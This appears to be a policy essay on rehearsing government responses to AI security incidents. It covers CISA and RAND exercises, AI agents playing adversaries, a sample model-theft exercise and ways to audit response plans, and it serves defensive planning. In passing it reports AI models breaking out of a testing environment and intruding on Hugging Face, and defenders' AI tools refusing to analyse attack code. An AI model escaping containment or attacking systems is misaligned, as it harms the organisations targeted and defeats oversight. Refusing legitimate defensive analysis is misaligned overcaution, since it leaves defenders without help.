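The US government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. At a Microsoft office in Virginia, CISA led officials and company experts through a four-hour simulation of a cyber incident involving an AI system. Participants concluded that such an attack needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA tested a draft of its playbook in a second exercise and published it about seven months after the first exercise. The scenario was an attack on a system that uses AI, so it did not test how officials would respond to a stolen copy of a model.

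RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario is closer to the subject. It is part of a series that Rich Girven of RAND describes as practice for crises that have not happened yet. In the scenario, a simulated National Security Council learns that China suddenly has a powerful AI for hacking. Players tended to favour acquiring the system or disrupting it. Disruption has the problems already described, above all surviving copies and the risk of escalation. If American players want to acquire a rival's cyber model as soon as they hear of it, Chinese officials may well have felt the same about Mythos Preview in April 2026.

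Players' assumptions may explain some of this preference. In another scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series, players favoured more aggressive responses if they thought the first country to get advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). A stolen cyber model offers a less lasting advantage, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, run four times in 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. Players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected, and the United States could not carry out all of them at once. Smith and colleagues found that players who suspected China wanted to move forces to prevent action around Taiwan. Those who suspected terrorists wanted China to join an international coalition, and those who suspected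 a rogue AI wanted China's help to lock down networks.

Players did find some steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they discovered they had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors instead.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe ran them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government funds and publicly backs, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government can still put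 pressure on the developer. In the second turn, that pressure no longer helps because a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

RAND published these results on 1 July. About six weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the second turn was a good guess.

Without agreed thresholds, players spent their time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They could not test the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Acting against FlowGPT also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. American planners may underestimate this difficulty because their leading developers are private. Players found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than silence or a broad public warning. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

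### Exercises with an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026 the Washington think tank CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the United States and an AI agent played China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent had learned from Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, freight rail and logistics software, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than the other side.

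The Americans spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, then moved on to logistics software that the Americans had left exposed. CSIS concluded that an adaptive attacker shifts towards whatever defenders neglect.

That is plausible, but the rules made it likely. Suppose each side has 30 tokens (an invented figure) and the defender puts three on each of the ten targets. The attacker needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five by ignoring the other five. Any competent player would concentrate its attacks under these rules, whether or not Beijing would do so in reality.

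CSIS also says the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, which is hard to accept without something to compare the agent with. A George Mason University exercise on Arctic defence handled this more carefully by asking defence attachés and Russia specialists to judge an AI that played Russia. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found the AI's behaviour coherent, but acknowledges that expert judgement was a substitute for real Russian opponents, and the experts sometimes had widely different concerns. An AI opponent can still be useful for trying many attacks with few resources.

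The US Army held a looser discussion in April 2026. Executives from 14 technology companies joined US Cyber Command to consider an adversary whose AI repeatedly attacked Army networks and adapted to each defence, Breaking Defense reports. Afterwards the Army planned to test two possible sets of AI agents, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The Army may well need them, but technology executives were likely to recommend more technology whatever the scenario.

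### A sample exercise in three stages

The exercise below is invented. It takes three hours and needs about a dozen players, including a developer's security staff, the lead agency, CISA, an intelligence official, a government lawyer, a health official and someone from an allied government. The players should use the actual plan, including its contact list and draft orders.

| Stage | What is known | Who must decide | Errors to watch for |
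|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 2:10 a.m. (45 minutes of play) | Over four days, 300 gigabytes have left a developer's data centre for an unknown address. A restricted model's weights, 2 terabytes in all, were on the same servers. An engineer's account opened them on Thursday for no recorded reason. | The developer's duty officer, on disconnecting the servers. The lead agency, on how to grade the loss. | Ruling out theft because the transfer is smaller than the file, when a thief may have compressed it. Waiting to question the engineer before cutting the connection. Suspending customers while the transfer continues. |
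| Six weeks later (60 minutes) | A foreign company launches an online model that answers much like the developer's and repeats one of its rare mistakes. Nobody outside the company can examine its weights. | The lead agency, on tests and warnings. The head of government, on accusing anyone in public. | Treating similar answers as proof of theft, when distillation could explain them. Letting an argument about sanctions delay repairs. Leaving allies to learn of the suspicion from the press. |
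| Three weeks after that (75 minutes) | Attackers have locked patient records at 14 hospitals in two countries through an unknown flaw in shared scheduling software. Nothing links them to the foreign model. | Hospital managers, on isolating systems. CISA and its foreign counterpart, on warnings. The software maker, on releasing a fix. | Asking who did it before asking which other hospitals use the software. Sending a warning with no instructions. Installing an untested fix everywhere at once. |

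The facilitator should run the exercise at least three times, with a different group and a different hidden truth each time. In one run, a spy took the weights. In another, the foreign company distilled the model, and the engineer was simply careless. In the third, the company built its own model, and the data was a badly labelled backup. To keep that third explanation plausible, the developer's model should be about four months old by the second stage. Representative Michael McCaul said in July that China was three to five months behind, Defense One reported.

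At the end of each stage, every player should privately write down how likely they think a theft is. If the group's average reaches 90% in all three runs, its members are responding to the drama of the scenario rather than the evidence, and they would probably impose sanctions too early in a real case.

The facilitator should also build failures into the exercise. During the first stage, the lead official could be on a flight without phone service, which tests whether the deputy knows about the job. During the third, the hospitals' AI tools could refuse to examine the attackers' code, as happened to Hugging Face's defenders during the July intrusion by OpenAI's models. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) explains that the tools could not tell a defender from an attacker, and that Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A hospital without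 such a model would have to find one during the attack.

### How an outsider could judge a plan

A plan can read well and still fail because a phone number is out of date. These tests look for failures of that kind.

| Test | How to check it | Can anyone measure it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to a decision-maker | Raise a test alarm without notice and time it until a named official is ready to decide | Yes, if the developer and the government agree to a drill; nobody seems to have published a result |
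| Time to revoke all access | Give a test user accounts on every platform, then time how long it takes to close them all | Yes, by the developer and its cloud partners |
| Share of critical operators reachable in a day | Send a test warning and count replies from people who could act on it | Yes, from a random sample |
| Whether lawyers have checked the powers | Ask for a legal opinion and a draft order for each planned action | Partly; outsiders can read the law but not the drafts |
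| Whether the plan includes allies | Ask each ally for its contact and the date it last took part in a drill | Partly; each ally can check its own position |

Anthropic's shutdown in June took less than five hours, which gives a rough figure for the second test. Closing one intruder's accounts should take much less time, but only if the developer knows about all of them, including any that a vendor or cloud company manages.

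The third test is probably the most useful for the effort involved. An auditor who sent a warning to 300 randomly chosen American hospitals and got useful replies from 210 could estimate that 70% of American hospitals were reachable, give or take about five percentage points. Sending the warning on a Saturday night would give a more realistic estimate. A reply only shows that someone read the message, so the auditor should call the hospitals a week later and ask whether they have installed the fix.

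Legal readiness also differs between actions, so a single yes or no would hide gaps. A government might have a sound draft order for preserving a cloud company's records but nothing for suspending a model. The June export order would have scored well if judged only on speed, despite its disputed legal basis.

Some existing figures can supplement these tests. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 probably took nearly seven times as long. Anyone can repeat this comparison for each new model without seeing secret documents.

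None of the five tests covers the delay before detection, which was the main problem in April. Cutting the time to reach a decision-maker from six hours to one would have shortened the intruders' two weeks of access by less than 2%. A developer should therefore hire testers to act as intruders and try to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. Catching all 20 attempts in a test would be encouraging, but a system that misses one attempt in seven on average would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

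### Objections to relying on exercises

Exercises reflect their designers' assumptions. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency, for example, so players' requests for ways to counterattack a rogue AI are unsurprising. Running the scenario four times with different people helps prevent one unusual group from skewing the results, but it doesn't guard against a mistake in the scenario. The players were also an unusual sample. Of the 50, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials.

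Varying the hidden facts and hiring outsiders to write the scenario both help with this. RAND also has a good suggestion for future runs, which is to give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it. Players who have to follow a plan will find out which parts are wrong, whereas those who start without one will often conclude that they need one.

It is hard to make players feel the consequences of their choices. A minister in an exercise can disconnect every hospital in the country without harming a patient. Real officials also bring old disputes with them, as they did with Anthropic in June, and few scenarios include a company that many of the players already distrust. A facilitator can add some pressure by charging each hour of isolation to a fixed budget, but an exercise is still poor evidence of what a government would dare to do. It is better evidence of what officials cannot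 do, because a legal power they lack in the exercise is one they would also lack in a crisis.

Secrecy also prevents the public from assessing a plan. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether anyone has rehearsed the White House's unpublished framework for testing models. Even a government that keeps its triggers secret has little reason to hide how long a drill took or what share of hospitals answered a test message, as long as it does not name the hospitals that did not answer. Auditors with security clearance could check the legal opinions and report to the legislature on whether they exist.

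Governments could also publish a list of what each exercise left untested. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* notes questions that an exercise on attacks by foreign states was not designed to answer. If CISA had published such a list for its 2024 exercise, it could have included model theft, and someone might have rehearsed a response to that before April 2026.
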